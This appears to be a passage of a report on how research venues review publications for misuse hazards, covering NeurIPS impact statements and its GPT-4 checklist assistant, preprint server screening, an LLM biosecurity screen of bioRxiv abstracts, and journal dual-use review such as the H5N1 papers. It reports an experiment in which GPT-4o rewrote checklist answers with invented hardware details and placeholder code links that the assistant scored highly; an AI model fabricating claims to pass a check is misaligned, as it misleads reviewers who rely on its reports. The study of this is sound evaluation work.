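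Checklist answers differ in how much information they give reviewers. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) justifies its answer with one sentence stating that the work has no societal impact. The sentence repeats the guidance's definition of "not applicable" almost word for word, although the guidance asks authors to explain why their work has no impact. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) names the section and appendix that discuss benefits such as reducing a model's compliance with harmful requests, so a reviewer can look them up. The one-sentence answer may be just as accurate, but a reviewer would have to read the whole paper to find out.

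### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues examined the impact statements in all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements individually. They classed 185 of these as opt-outs, or 10 per cent of all papers, including 45 of the 74 they found ambiguous. Counting none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would lower the share to 7 per cent, and counting all of them would raise it to 11 per cent. Opt-outs made up a quarter of theory papers, compared with 2 per cent of papers on applications.

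The median statement was 138 words long. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that kind of analysis. Few research groups can spare people for such work.

Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, which they call a crude proxy for how willing authors were to discuss harms. Their count of the word "malicious" is more useful for hazard review. It appeared 113 times in total, so at most 6 per cent of the statements can have used it, although authors can describe misuse in other words. By comparison, "privacy" appeared 403 times.

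Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of statements more closely, stopping at 300 because further statements were adding little. The first author sorted passages into themes that emerged during the reading, and the co-authors met regularly to check the groupings, though another reader might have sorted some passages differently.

| Theme | Statements | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 | 30% |
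| Bias and fairness | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 58 | 19.3% |
| Environment | 30 | 10% |
| Labour | 19 | 6.3% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 18 | 6% |

These figures do not measure how often authors named a harm. The privacy theme includes methods that protect personal data as well as those that could help with surveillance, and the bias theme includes ways of reducing bias. The misinformation theme is the closest to misuse, but at least one of its papers was about detecting harmful articles. The researchers describe misuse by malicious actors as a recurring theme but did not count it, so the number of authors who warned of it in 2020 is unknown.

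They did not measure how specific the warnings were either, but their examples vary widely. A paper on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, ended its statement by noting that any such method, including its own, might have military uses. This is true of the whole field and gives a reviewer nothing to assess. A paper on image generation more helpfully explained that its technique, by making content easier to create, could lower the technical barrier for people who want to make harmful deepfakes. From this, a reviewer can learn who might misuse the method and what the paper would add to their abilities, which is a good start on estimating marginal hazard.

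Other authors argued that their work was safe because its marginal hazard was low. One team wrote that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one.

About a fifth of the statements (62) included advice on using AI safely or effectively. This category combines suggestions for detecting deepfakes and regulating risky technology with advice to check a model's assumptions or keep a human involved. Checking assumptions helps careful users avoid mistakes but does not stop deliberate misuse. In 22 statements, the authors recommended precautions without saying who should take them.

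### Misuse in language research

ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for its 2021 conference required a discussion of ethics only if the paper might raise ethical issues, so an author who overlooked a hazard had no reason to write about it.

In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2025) searched 3,357 language-processing papers from 2022 and 4,691 from 2023 for ethics statements. They found statements in 480 of the 2022 papers (about 14 per cent) and 1,100 of the 2023 papers (about 23 per cent), though their automated search for section headings probably missed some. They compiled these 1,580 statements into a collection called EthiCon.

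Two annotators recorded the concerns in each statement and sorted the text into categories, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the annotators was fairly high (Cohen's kappa was 0.77), but they only had to agree on what each statement contained, which is much easier than agreeing on whether a paper is dangerous.

Sixty-seven per cent of the 2023 statements contained disclaimers, typically that the authors had no ethical concerns, had paid their annotators fairly or had followed the ACL code. Only 40 per cent listed concerns, 37 per cent described precautions the authors had taken and 27 per cent contained suggestions for others. Many fell into more than one category.

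Over a third of the papers raised no ethical concern. Among the rest, misuse was one of the most common concerns, along with bias, privacy, misinformation, toxic language and environmental damage. Language researchers are evidently aware that people might misuse their work. However, in a count of concerns, a passing reference to "potential misuse" counts the same as a detailed account of how an attack would work.

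Security research is a harder test because researchers often publish methods of attack. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), most of the NLP security papers in its sample did not mention misuse, and none discussed dual use. Misuse came up most often in papers on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, and least often in papers on adversarial attacks, which alter a model's input to make it fail. Some authors who proposed defences claimed their work carried no risk.

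These authors should be especially good at spotting misuse, so their silence about it is a bad sign for any system that relies on authors to disclose hazards. They may have thought about misuse and still left it out, since security researchers often publish an attack to get it fixed and may see the danger as too obvious to mention. Either way, an ethics reviewer would learn nothing about the danger from the statement.

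Organisers could use language models to search thousands of statements for concerns. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this with four models, which usually picked out the right concerns but had trouble with negation. Three of the four listed privacy as a concern for a paper whose authors wrote that they foresaw no significant harm and that their work protected privacy. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't find a hazard that isn't in the statement.

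### Expertise and incentives

Prunkl and colleagues set out the case for and against the 2020 requirement soon after NeurIPS introduced it. The main argument for it is that researchers understand the technical limits of their work and can often foresee its applications before regulators have heard of it. An early warning gives other people time to build defences or write rules. Having to think about consequences may also lead researchers to choose different projects. If many authors independently name the same risk, policymakers have some evidence that the field takes it seriously.

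However, predicting how society will use a general-purpose technique is hard even for specialists, and most computer scientists have no training in it. Writing a good impact statement also takes time that authors would rather spend on the paper. In a survey of 50 researchers cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. More detailed instructions might help, but Prunkl and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive guidance produces boilerplate. They also worry that a reassuring statement could give authors and readers a false sense of security.

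An experiment with British research grants supports some of these worries. A funding body asked nanoscientists to list the environmental, health, societal and ethical risks of their proposed projects. Most listed fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety, very few discussed environmental impacts, and none discussed future effects on society. Applicants said in interviews that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

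The 2020 statements partly support both sides. Three quarters of theory papers included a real attempt at a statement, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out. Many researchers are clearly willing to reflect. For misuse, though, the argument from expertise is weaker than it looks, because knowing how a method works doesn't mean knowing what an attacker needs, as the mousepox case illustrates.

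Incentives are a bigger problem. Researchers tend to emphasise the benefits of their work, and companies may have commercial or legal reasons to play down the risks. The chatbot researchers, for example, may not want to admit that they never warned the affected companies. If they write only that "malicious actors could misuse this method", they have technically answered the question and given the reviewer much less to object to.

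NeurIPS has tried to solve a similar problem with the disclosure of scientific weaknesses. In its checklist guidance, it promises to tell reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations. It would be hard to make the same promise about misuse, because an honest answer might reveal a good reason to reject the paper.

A frank impact statement can also create an attention hazard if it describes in detail how someone could misuse the work. Authors could give the details to the organisers in confidence and publish a more general version.

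Prunkl and colleagues suggest prizes for good impact statements, outside experts in peer review and efforts to reduce the legal and reputational risks of disclosure. These measures would not change when authors write the statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues conclude from the wording of the 2020 statements that most authors wrote them near the end of their projects, when it was too late to design the research differently.

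### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

In 2024 NeurIPS let authors try a checklist assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 before they submitted their papers. Taking part was voluntary, and reviewers never saw the results. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the paper's text and the authors' answer and justification, then wrote comments and gave a score. Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 papers.

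The assistant recommended improvements to between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, about 70 per cent found it useful and 70 per cent planned to make changes. The share who had expected it to be useful was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who found it useful. In 52 comments about problems, 20 authors complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case, the model treated a paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed interpretability.

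Authors resubmitted 40 of the papers. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as the originals. Three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". They may have added a discussion of impacts, or just noticed one that was already there.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could cheat. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware and a placeholder link to code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

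The assistant was also unreliable on the question about the code of ethics. Its scores on that question varied about as much when it reread the same paper as they did between papers, so authors could learn very little about their own paper from a score. On the other 14 questions, its scores varied less between readings of the same paper than between papers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably be more consistent and harder to fool. But the assistant could not open external links, so it would not have seen dangerous code in an online repository.

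A paper may be hazardous even if every answer on its checklist is true. The chatbot paper could truthfully answer "yes" to the question about negative impacts, which asks only whether the paper discusses them. It might also answer "not applicable" to the question about safeguards, which covers risky data and models but does not mention attack methods described in the text. Two other questions ask whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results and whether the code and data are openly available. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but if an attack paper can answer "yes" to both questions, a malicious reader has everything needed to repeat the attack.

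## What do preprint servers check, and what gets through?

At bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine, a scientist or clinician considers whether posting a paper could harm the public. arXiv, which most AI researchers use, has no explicit rule about misuse. None of the three appears to publish how many papers it has rejected as hazardous, so outsiders can study only the papers that were posted.

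A preprint server is often the first place anyone outside the authors' institution sees the finished work. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) points out that researchers should ideally identify dual-use concerns earlier, but that many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their results for release.

### Screening at bioRxiv and medRxiv

bioRxiv (2022) describes two rounds of screening. In the first, staff with scientific and editorial expertise check that the submission is complete, that it is a research paper with data, and that it contains no photographs of patients. Software looks for plagiarism and for material that has already appeared online.

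The paper then goes to an Affiliate, a volunteer who leads a research group. Affiliates consider whether the paper presents biological research and whether posting it as a preprint could harm the public. If they have concerns, the staff discuss the paper and can consult bioRxiv's founders, other Affiliates or outside advisers. They may return it to the authors to fix the problem, or decline it.

All this typically takes 24 to 48 hours, though weekends and difficult papers can make it longer. Authors cannot choose the day bioRxiv posts their paper, so a team that wants to delay publication as a precaution has to delay submission.

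medRxiv (2022) follows the same two rounds, with clinicians and other health professionals as its Affiliates. Its staff also check for ethics approval, trial registration and details that might identify a patient. Screening typically takes two to four days.

The examples of harm that both servers give are mostly misleading health claims. bioRxiv mentions papers that dispute the link between tobacco and cancer, and medRxiv mentions papers that might make people less willing to follow public health measures. Such papers are usually dangerous because readers may believe false claims, unlike information hazards, which come from true information.

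medRxiv's FAQ lists dual-use research of concern among the material that could endanger the public. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) compared the three servers' published policies. They found that bioRxiv screened for material that might pose "a health or biosecurity risk", but found no explanation of what that covered. *Preprinting Microbiology* (2017) had already urged preprint servers to adopt transparent policies on dual-use research.

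A detailed public list of criteria would show malicious readers what experts consider dangerous, which is a reason to keep the criteria somewhat vague. But an Affiliate guided only by the words "public harm" must rely on personal judgement.

The preprint server bioRxiv does not accept step-by-step laboratory protocols on their own, which probably also keeps out some risky material. Smith and Sandbrink warn that detailed protocols can reduce the skill someone needs to carry out a dangerous procedure. However, the rule concerns the type of article rather than its danger, and authors can still describe a method in a research paper that contains data.

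medRxiv takes papers only in English because its staff cannot screen for dangerous content in other languages. It posts supplementary files as the authors supply them, and asks only that screeners can easily open them. A screener who wants to rule out a data hazard would need to read those files too, since they often contain the most specific detail.

### "Better after peer review"

When bioRxiv or medRxiv declines a paper because of possible harm, it usually tells the authors that the work would be better published after peer review. Sever (2026), who co-founded both servers, recalls in *The Story behind the Science* that this happened so often that staff abbreviated it to "BAPR". A few years before the COVID-19 pandemic, he told the NSABB that dual-use papers would fall into the same category.

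Deferring to peer review makes sense for a doubtful health claim, because reviewers may find the mistake. It makes less sense for an information hazard, because peer review does not make a dangerous method safer and might make it more reliable. The server is leaving the decision to a journal, which may not have a policy on dual-use research.

The COVID-19 pandemic made it harder to apply restrictions on research into pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Smith and Sandbrink report that medRxiv had previously declined such work, but began accepting studies of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because other scientists urgently needed to know about new variants. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, asked what such a restriction could mean when the pathogen was already causing a pandemic.

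Sever and his colleagues discussed the question with outside experts. Marc Lipsitch, Arturo Casadevall and later Michael Imperiale agreed to advise on any papers the staff were unsure about. Sever says "there were few issues" but does not say how many papers the advisers saw. Hazardous submissions may have been rare, or the staff may seldom have recognised them.

Sever also argues that the added hazard was low. By the time new variants were emerging, the virus was spreading through billions of people, which he thought was enhancing it more than any laboratory study the servers might receive. His argument is good for work on a virus already circulating widely, but it doesn't apply to a pathogen that has not yet spread.

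The servers stopped accepting any papers that predicted COVID-19 treatments from computer modelling alone, rather than judging each one individually. They did so partly because they worried that people would rush to buy common medicines. Sever says scientists and clinicians generally approved, since serious researchers would also have laboratory evidence. The rule targeted poor evidence rather than misuse, but it shows that a preprint server can quickly restrict a whole category of papers if its staff can recognise the category at a glance.

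### Moderation at arXiv

arXiv's check is much lighter. Its guide *Volunteer Moderators* says that a moderator may typically screen 10 papers in a day, which takes about 10 minutes. Moderators are subject experts who check whether a paper is in the right category and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, they do nothing and arXiv posts it.

arXiv may decline papers for reasons such as plagiarism, lack of originality, poor presentation or offensive images. The list does not mention misuse. Smith and Sandbrink likewise found no reference to dual use, safety or security in arXiv's explanation of moderation in 2022. arXiv does reserve the right to decline any submission, so it could refuse a paper that a moderator thought dangerous. But nothing in the guide asks moderators to look for danger, and a minute per paper gives them little chance of finding it.

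arXiv does not send regular updates about papers it puts on hold. Authors can ask about the delay after 48 hours, according to *Why is my submission on Hold?*, and arXiv eventually posts the paper or contacts them. Authors can appeal if arXiv declines their paper, but nobody can appeal on their behalf, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

The chatbot paper from the earlier example would probably pass moderation. A moderator would see a research paper on computer security, in a suitable category and with proper references. If the appendix contained working prompts, the moderator would be unlikely to read far enough to find them, and would have no specific rule to apply if they did.

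arXiv also accepts papers in quantitative biology, so authors can try it if bioRxiv turns them down. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. Authors have other options too, since an analysis they cite found that only 68 per cent of preprint servers did any screening before posting.

### What the servers do not publish

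bioRxiv reported in 2022 that about 5 per cent of submissions did not meet its criteria. At that rate, it would turn away roughly 2,800 papers for every 53,000 it posted. But the 5 per cent includes review articles, papers on the wrong subject and everything else that bioRxiv doesn't accept. Possible misuse might account for hundreds of those papers or for none.

medRxiv's account of its screening does not include an overall rate. Neither server reports how often Affiliates raise a concern about misuse, how often outside advisers agree with them, or whether authors remove anything when they get a paper back. arXiv has no misuse category to count.

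These figures would show how much the servers catch. Estimating what they miss would also require a second review of some posted papers, preferably by experts who did not know the first screeners' decisions.

### A language model reads the abstracts

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a check, though it used a language model instead of experts. The researchers collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language papers that bioRxiv had posted in 2024 and 2025. They then used a keyword filter to select papers that mentioned particular pathogens, toxins, chemical agents, laboratory procedures or policy terms. The keywords came from US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

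The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 per cent. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered types of DURC, such as work that makes a pathogen more virulent, and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five, which they call governance criteria, to detect technical detail that could help someone misuse a dangerous agent.

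GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

| Stage or result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Titles and abstracts collected | 52,713 |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 2,361 |
| Scored by GPT-4.1 | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for DURC | 114 |
| Flagged for pandemic potential | 142 |
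| Flagged on governance criteria | 53 |
| Flagged in all three groups | 13 |

The last four rows overlap because a paper could meet criteria in more than one group. If the other 1,361 papers that passed the filter were similar, the model would have flagged about 548 of the 2,361, or about 1 per cent of the whole collection. That is a small share to support the description, in the paper's abstract, of knowledge close to dual-use research as "routinely present" on bioRxiv.

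### What a flag means

A flag does not show that bioRxiv made a mistake. A score of 3 means "moderate" evidence, and the researchers told GPT-4.1 to count indirect evidence, such as an experimental design that implied a concern the abstract never mentioned. Each paper also had 17 chances to reach the threshold, which the researchers chose themselves without testing whether biosecurity experts would have chosen the same one.

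One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people. A study of a vaccine against such a pathogen could meet this criterion. Of the 142 papers flagged for pandemic potential, 86 had no DURC flag, so some may have been flagged only because they studied a dangerous virus.

The researchers' example was a paper on how a bat coronavirus might spread to humans, which averaged more than 3 on three criteria. They call its public health goal legitimate and say the result does not suggest that its authors were negligent. The work also appeared in the journal *PLoS Pathogens*, so it passed peer review.

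GPT-4.1 had access to much less of each paper than bioRxiv's screeners did. It was not given the methods, supplementary files or code, which normally contain the detail someone would need to repeat an experiment. It could therefore flag a paper that left out everything dangerous, or miss one whose abstract seemed harmless but whose appendix contained dangerous information.

The collection also contained only papers that bioRxiv had posted, so it excluded any dangerous papers the server had declined in those two years. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had no large-scale human validation and describe the scores as agreement between runs of an algorithm rather than definitive judgements of risk.

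The researchers tested the model on two sets of papers that should have scored low. A random sample of 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had discarded averaged 0.02 out of 5 across the criteria, and 500 random arXiv papers averaged 0.001, so the model evidently did not rate papers as dangerous indiscriminately. But the researchers did not report a matching test on papers that experts already considered dangerous, so the study does not show how many of those the model would miss.

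The filter may have missed some papers, despite the low average score among those it discarded. Each of the 500 papers received 17 scores, so the average could be 0.02 even if more than 50 papers had a single score of 3 and zeros on everything else. The real number may well be zero, but the researchers do not report it. If even one discarded paper in 500 deserved a flag, the filter would have missed about 100 papers in the full collection.

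The scores also depended heavily on the model. The papers that passed the keyword filter averaged 1.162 with GPT-4.1 but only 0.19 with GPT-OSS, which OpenAI lets people download. GPT-OSS would therefore probably have flagged far fewer papers at the same threshold.

### How consistent the model was

Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the three runs agreed. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.797 across the 17 criteria. They followed Krippendorff's advice that alpha should be at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. No criterion reached 0.80, but by their count eight reached at least 0.67.

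GPT-OSS ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. The paper's summary lists ten criteria on which it reached 0.67, but the individual results show only five.

These figures measure only how consistent each model's scores were between runs, not whether the scores were right. Averaging three runs reduces the effect of inconsistency, but a paper near the threshold could still be flagged in one set of runs but not in another.

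GPT-4.1 was least consistent on two of the governance criteria that a hazard reviewer would especially want to know about: ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent (alpha = 0.33) and details relevant to turning one into a weapon (alpha = 0.40). The researchers attribute the low values to the model's inconsistency and their own ambiguous definitions. Abstracts may also contain too little of this detail for a model to judge.

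The DURC results are harder to interpret because the labels for many of the nine criteria change within the paper. The fourth criterion is a change in which species a pathogen can infect, according to the chart of scores, but enhanced transmissibility in the table of agreement figures. The sixth changes from the tissues a pathogen infects to its ability to evade the immune system. A reader therefore cannot be sure which agreement figure belongs to which criterion.

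Sharma and colleagues say they are releasing their annotated dataset so that others can check their work. If the dataset identifies the flagged papers, it gives malicious readers a shortlist, which is a small attention hazard. The paper's impact statement discusses the use of such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, but not this risk.

### Five papers a week

About 548 flags in two years would be just over five a week. If an expert spent half an hour on each, the reading would take less than three hours a week. bioRxiv could probably manage that, although it might struggle to find people who can judge a threat and are available within its usual 48 hours.

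Nobody knows how many of the 548 papers bioRxiv should have withheld. If it was five, experts who recognised all of them would still read about 110 papers for each one they found. If they also wrongly withheld 2 per cent of the 543 harmless papers, they would block about 11, or twice the number of hazardous ones. The reading would take little effort, so false alarms would mostly burden authors whose harmless work the server delayed or declined.

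A server with less time could start with papers flagged in all three groups. At the same rate, it would receive about 31 of these in two years, or one every three to four weeks. But this would help only if the most hazardous papers tended to get flags in all three groups, which nobody has tested.

Authors could do some of the sorting. Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers offer checkboxes for declaring DURC. Smith and Sandbrink propose that servers accept only papers whose authors declare that the work has no dual-use potential. Either declaration would have the same strengths and weaknesses as impact statements. Smith and Sandbrink would also like servers to share their concerns about particular papers.

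### An objection after posting

In June 2020, Starr, Greaney and colleagues posted a preprint on how many mutations affected part of the virus that causes COVID-19. Smith and Sandbrink later cited it when they warned that malicious actors could use public datasets from such experiments to help enhance a pandemic pathogen, though they acknowledged that the experiments were important for designing vaccines.

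They proposed keeping risky data in repositories that check who is asking for access, much as medical databases protect patients' records. Scientists could still publish their findings, and others could apply to see the data. The checks would hinder some malicious readers, but they would also slow down vaccine researchers, who had good reason to hurry in 2020.

Smith and Sandbrink also cited several papers on engineering viruses that bioRxiv had posted as a sign of "a fairly permissive standard". That is a reasonable reading, but the papers could also have passed a strict check if the screeners had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks or that the methods were already well known. bioRxiv does not publish the reasons for its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

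Objections raised at this stage come too late to do much. medRxiv does not let authors remove a posted paper, and has itself removed papers for legal or safety reasons only in "extremely rare cases". If authors withdraw a paper, it stays online with a "Withdrawn" watermark. They can post a revised version without the dangerous detail, but medRxiv keeps the original available in the paper's history.

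## Why does dual-use review at journals seldom change a paper?

Journals flag very few papers as possible misuse hazards, and editors publish nearly all of those. When an editor or adviser has wanted to cut details from a paper, the main difficulty has usually been getting those details to scientists with a good reason to see them. This record also matters for preprint servers, because bioRxiv and medRxiv leave the decision on some doubtful papers to journals.

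### From keyword search to committee

In 2003, 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed on guidelines for papers that someone might misuse. As *Dual dual-use research of concern* summarises them, editors should consider modifying or even refusing a paper if the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential benefit to society. The editors also agreed that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. An editor who removes a dangerous method may therefore remove detail that other scientists need to reproduce the work.

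The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has one of the best-documented procedures. In *Biorisk Management Case Study*, Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe how ASM's 16 journals screen manuscripts. Software searches each one for worrying terms, including pathogens and toxins on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List. People also go through questions about how someone could misuse the work. The *Journal of Virology*, one of the 16, has searched for phrases such as "increased transmission" and has asked peer reviewers to comment on misuse even when the software finds nothing.

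Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief, who may pass them to a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. A paper on an anthrax vaccine would trigger the keyword search because the anthrax bacterium is on the list, and an editor could probably clear it quickly. A paper on research that made an unlisted microbe more dangerous might contain none of the keywords, so a person would have to notice the problem.

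Few journals have so much expertise. Imperiale and Casadevall wrote that journals are often poorly equipped for these decisions, and argued for a national board to help them. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (DURC), allows its editors to consult experts or send a paper for a separate peer review that considers only the risk of misuse. The policy also allows Springer to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication. Where relevant regulations exist, Springer expects authors to disclose whether their study may count as DURC.

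By 2023 the ASM journals had never rejected or redacted a paper because of dual-use concerns, though they had published some with an accompanying editorial. Imperiale and Casadevall describe this as normal. Editors usually ask the authors for more detail about safety and security precautions, and often publish an editorial on the scientific value of the work. These additions may reassure readers, but they don't remove anything a malicious reader could use.

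### How few papers journals flag

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected the figures that journals and research funders had released. The table combines them with the ASM record up to 2023.

| Organisation | What it screened | Flagged | Refused or cut for security reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after 2003 | a sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0 |
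| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | 0 refused |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | grant proposals, total not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | grant applications, total not given | 2 | 0 |

The ASM journals sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra biosecurity review, and the Nature group identified about one in 2,600 as having dual-use potential. Wellcome, a British medical charity, turned down the two later applications, but on scientific grounds.

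Scientists who searched for dual-use research found more of it. Holtcamp reports that Molly Stitt-Fischer and colleagues did an initial screening of 3,444 progress summaries submitted to the US National Institutes of Health in 2009, and flagged 2.9 per cent (about 100) as having dual-use potential. That is roughly 77 times the share at the Nature group, though part of the gap may come from differences in the research or in how broadly the screeners defined dual use. In the smaller screening described earlier, Megan Morgan and colleagues cleared every project they had flagged after reviewing it more closely. If journals searched harder, they would probably flag many more papers, but most could be false alarms.

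David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and his colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Holtcamp reports that of the 155 that replied, only 12 (7.7 per cent) had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 9 (5.8 per cent) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

The second figure could easily be too low. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had reviewed papers that turned out to be dual-use. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. The figure could also be too high, because editors who had dealt with such a paper may have been more likely to answer the survey.

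More recently, Hurst and Bobier examined top journals and found that roughly half of those in the life sciences had a policy on dual-use research, compared with 22 per cent of those in AI. Such policies have probably become more common, but the two studies can't show by how much, because leading journals are more likely to have formal policies than a random sample. Since most of the AI journals had no such policy, a team that submits a longer version of its chatbot paper to an AI journal may find that the editor has no procedure to follow.

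Researchers know even less about other sciences. Oltmann (2015), in *Dual Use Research*, emailed 7,500 editors across many disciplines, but only 10.1 per cent replied.

*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (Minari, Yoshizawa and Shinomiya, 2020) cites Patrone, Resnik and Chin's 2012 study of dual-use review for the conclusion that editors and reviewers hardly ever reject a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds.

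Most of the well-known cases fit this pattern. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors or their advisers eventually favoured publishing papers on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, on H5N1 and H7N1 influenza, and on synthesising horsepox. But one journal refused manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax because of security concerns.

Some changes may never have become public. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors had "on several occasions" persuaded authors to redact or modify details. But in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, several of whom had served on the NSABB, knew of no redaction for security reasons in the life sciences before that year. Both accounts could be right if editors had settled the earlier changes privately with authors, because readers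 of the final paper couldn't tell that an earlier draft had contained more.

### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011 the US government learned that *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though doctors may have missed milder cases. It rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people.

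US officials asked the NSABB for advice. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers without certain details, which scientists with a need to know could obtain separately. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal authority over publication. The journals and authors agreed anyway, but *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked.

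In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this type of research for 60 days. They later extended the pause to about a year.

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that February, participants heard information about the experiments that was not yet public. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the NSABB to consider revised versions of the papers with more information about how easily the viruses spread.

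In March the board changed its mind and voted to recommend full publication of both revised papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other. Both came out later that year. The Congressional Research Service (2012) describes them as modified versions, but Imperiale and Casadevall say that they contained full information. The review had led the authors to explain more without removing the details that had first worried the board.

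The board said it reversed itself because the new information made immediate misuse seem less likely and the benefits to public health seem greater. It had also found no workable way to share redacted details. In a letter leaked to the press, one member complained of a bias towards finding a way to "get us out of this difficult situation". The new information may well have been enough to settle the unanimous vote. The other vote is harder to interpret, because some of the 12 members in the majority might have preferred redaction had it been workable.

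### Open or classified

US policy left little room for publishing only part of a paper. National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, allowed scientists to publish the results of fundamental research freely unless the government classified them. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that there was "nothing in between" free publication and classification, except possibly export controls.

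Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the researchers had done the work in an unclassified setting. The US also can't classify foreign research, as the biologist Ron Atlas pointed out, and one of the two teams was Dutch.

Authors can still leave details out of a paper, but then somebody has to control access to them. If a vaccine researcher in another country had asked for the withheld H5N1 details, somebody would have had to check who the researcher was, decide whether the request was reasonable and take the blame if the information leaked. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to do this, partly because the case involved a Dutch laboratory and an international journal.

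Under the DURC policy that the US government introduced in March 2012, a funding agency could ask researchers to redact their publications voluntarily if they could not produce an acceptable plan for reducing a project's risks. This was an intermediate option, as the agency could otherwise classify the research or refuse or end its funding. A request for redaction did not settle who would be responsible for the redacted details.

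In 2013 the US health department set seven conditions, listed by Epstein, for funding certain risky H5N1 projects. One was that the researchers expected to share the resulting information widely. Under that rule, officials should not fund an experiment if they could see in advance that its results would be too dangerous to share. This is a more coherent policy than paying for a study and then trying to hide its results, but it doesn't help an editor when an experiment produces an unexpected hazard or when someone other than the department paid for it.

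### The missing botulinum sequence

The two botulinum papers of 2013 withheld information about the toxin, which then seemed untreatable, at their authors' own request. Casadevall and colleagues report that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual requirement to make the genetic sequence public. The authors had also consulted several US government agencies, according to Rappert, and kept the sequence out of the international databases where scientists normally deposit such data.

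The authors and journal kept the sequence secret mainly because anyone who had it could have produced the toxin by standard methods. They planned to withhold it until a treatment was available. They avoided the problem that had defeated the NSABB because they didn't promise to share the sequence with other scientists in the meantime.

Available antisera later turned out to work, which exposed a weakness in this plan. Everyone had been waiting for a treatment that already existed. If the toxin really had resisted treatment, the same secrecy would have slowed the search for an antitoxin. A plan to withhold information until something changes needs to give independent scientists enough access to check whether it has.

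### Managed access in 2025

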